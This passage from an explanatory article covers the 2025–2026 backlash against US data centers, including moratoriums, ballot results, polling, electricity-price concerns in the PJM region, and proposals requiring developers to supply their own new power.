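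At a Pittsburgh summit hosted by McCormick in July 2025, companies pledged roughly $90 billion for AI and energy in Pennsylvania. It is unclear how much of this they have built, and the total overstates what Pennsylvania would get. Google's $25 billion was for data centers across the PJM region, and the utility FirstEnergy's $15 billion was for its power network. Shapiro, who attended, argued a year later that data center speculators had filled the state. Speculative plans create few jobs, but they can raise electricity bills if PJM includes them in its forecasts.

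### Moratoriums and ballot measures

By August 2026 the number of local moratoriums on data centers had passed 500, and people had protested in 42 states, according to TNW. *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash* (Eastman, 2026) reports that in June Seattle banned construction for a year and voters in a California city banned it outright. Abbott says his rules in Texas have stopped about 1,800 projects. In a letter to the FBI, a House committee cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion worth of projects in Virginia alone, Walker reported.

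On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided with the opponents in nearly all of them, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures would restrict construction more than others, and such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where many residents are already angry, so the results exaggerate how unpopular data centers are nationally. The results are still strong evidence that the opposition is real, because they come from voters and not from online accounts that could be bots.

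Some opponents object to data centers anywhere. In a YouGov survey from August, 47% of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 24% said they were good. Among Democrats, 60% said they were bad, compared with 33% of Republicans, so Fetterman is right that his party is more hostile, but a third of Republicans is too many to attribute to left-wing activists. In Pennsylvania, 79% of people opposed a data center in their own community, according to a Franklin and Marshall College poll cited by The Center Square.

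### Would it be enough to make developers pay?

Developers could address the complaint about electricity prices without a halt if they supplied their own power. In the example with 100 power plants, the data center would pay $300 for the extra plant, and everyone else would still pay $50. Monitoring Analytics makes a similar recommendation. It wants new data centers either to provide their own generation or to buy it separately through 15-year contracts, which would also protect other customers if a developer pulled out.

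Utah already requires large data centers to supply their own power, and Deseret News reported that other states were considering the same rule. Cotton has introduced a bill that would let data centers build power systems separate from the public grid, according to Fox News (2026). In his letter about China, he acknowledged that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs. Support for protecting households from these costs is unusually broad for an AI issue and includes McCormick, Hickenlooper and Sanders.

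The power has to be new, though, because a data center that contracts with an existing plant takes power from other customers, who must then replace it. New gas plants can take years to build because manufacturers have long waiting lists for turbines, so a strict rule could delay some data centers almost as long as a moratorium would. But developers could still build wherever they found power, and the rule would reward those who found it quickly.

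Data centers that bring their own power would still use land and add traffic, and a gas plant next door might add noise and air pollution. Bringing their own power also wouldn't satisfy people who mainly object to AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most opponents dislike AI, technology companies, big money and construction in general, and that their more specific complaints are partly excuses. That is too dismissive of people in PJM's region, whose bills have gone up. But PJM covers only 13 states, so its prices can't explain protests in 42 states, even if some other regions have similar problems.

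In Texas, which is outside PJM, Governor Greg Abbott has told the state's utility commission and grid operator to shield residents from the cost of new infrastructure. He also wants projects audited before they go ahead and has raised the idea of banning the construction of data centers in rural areas.
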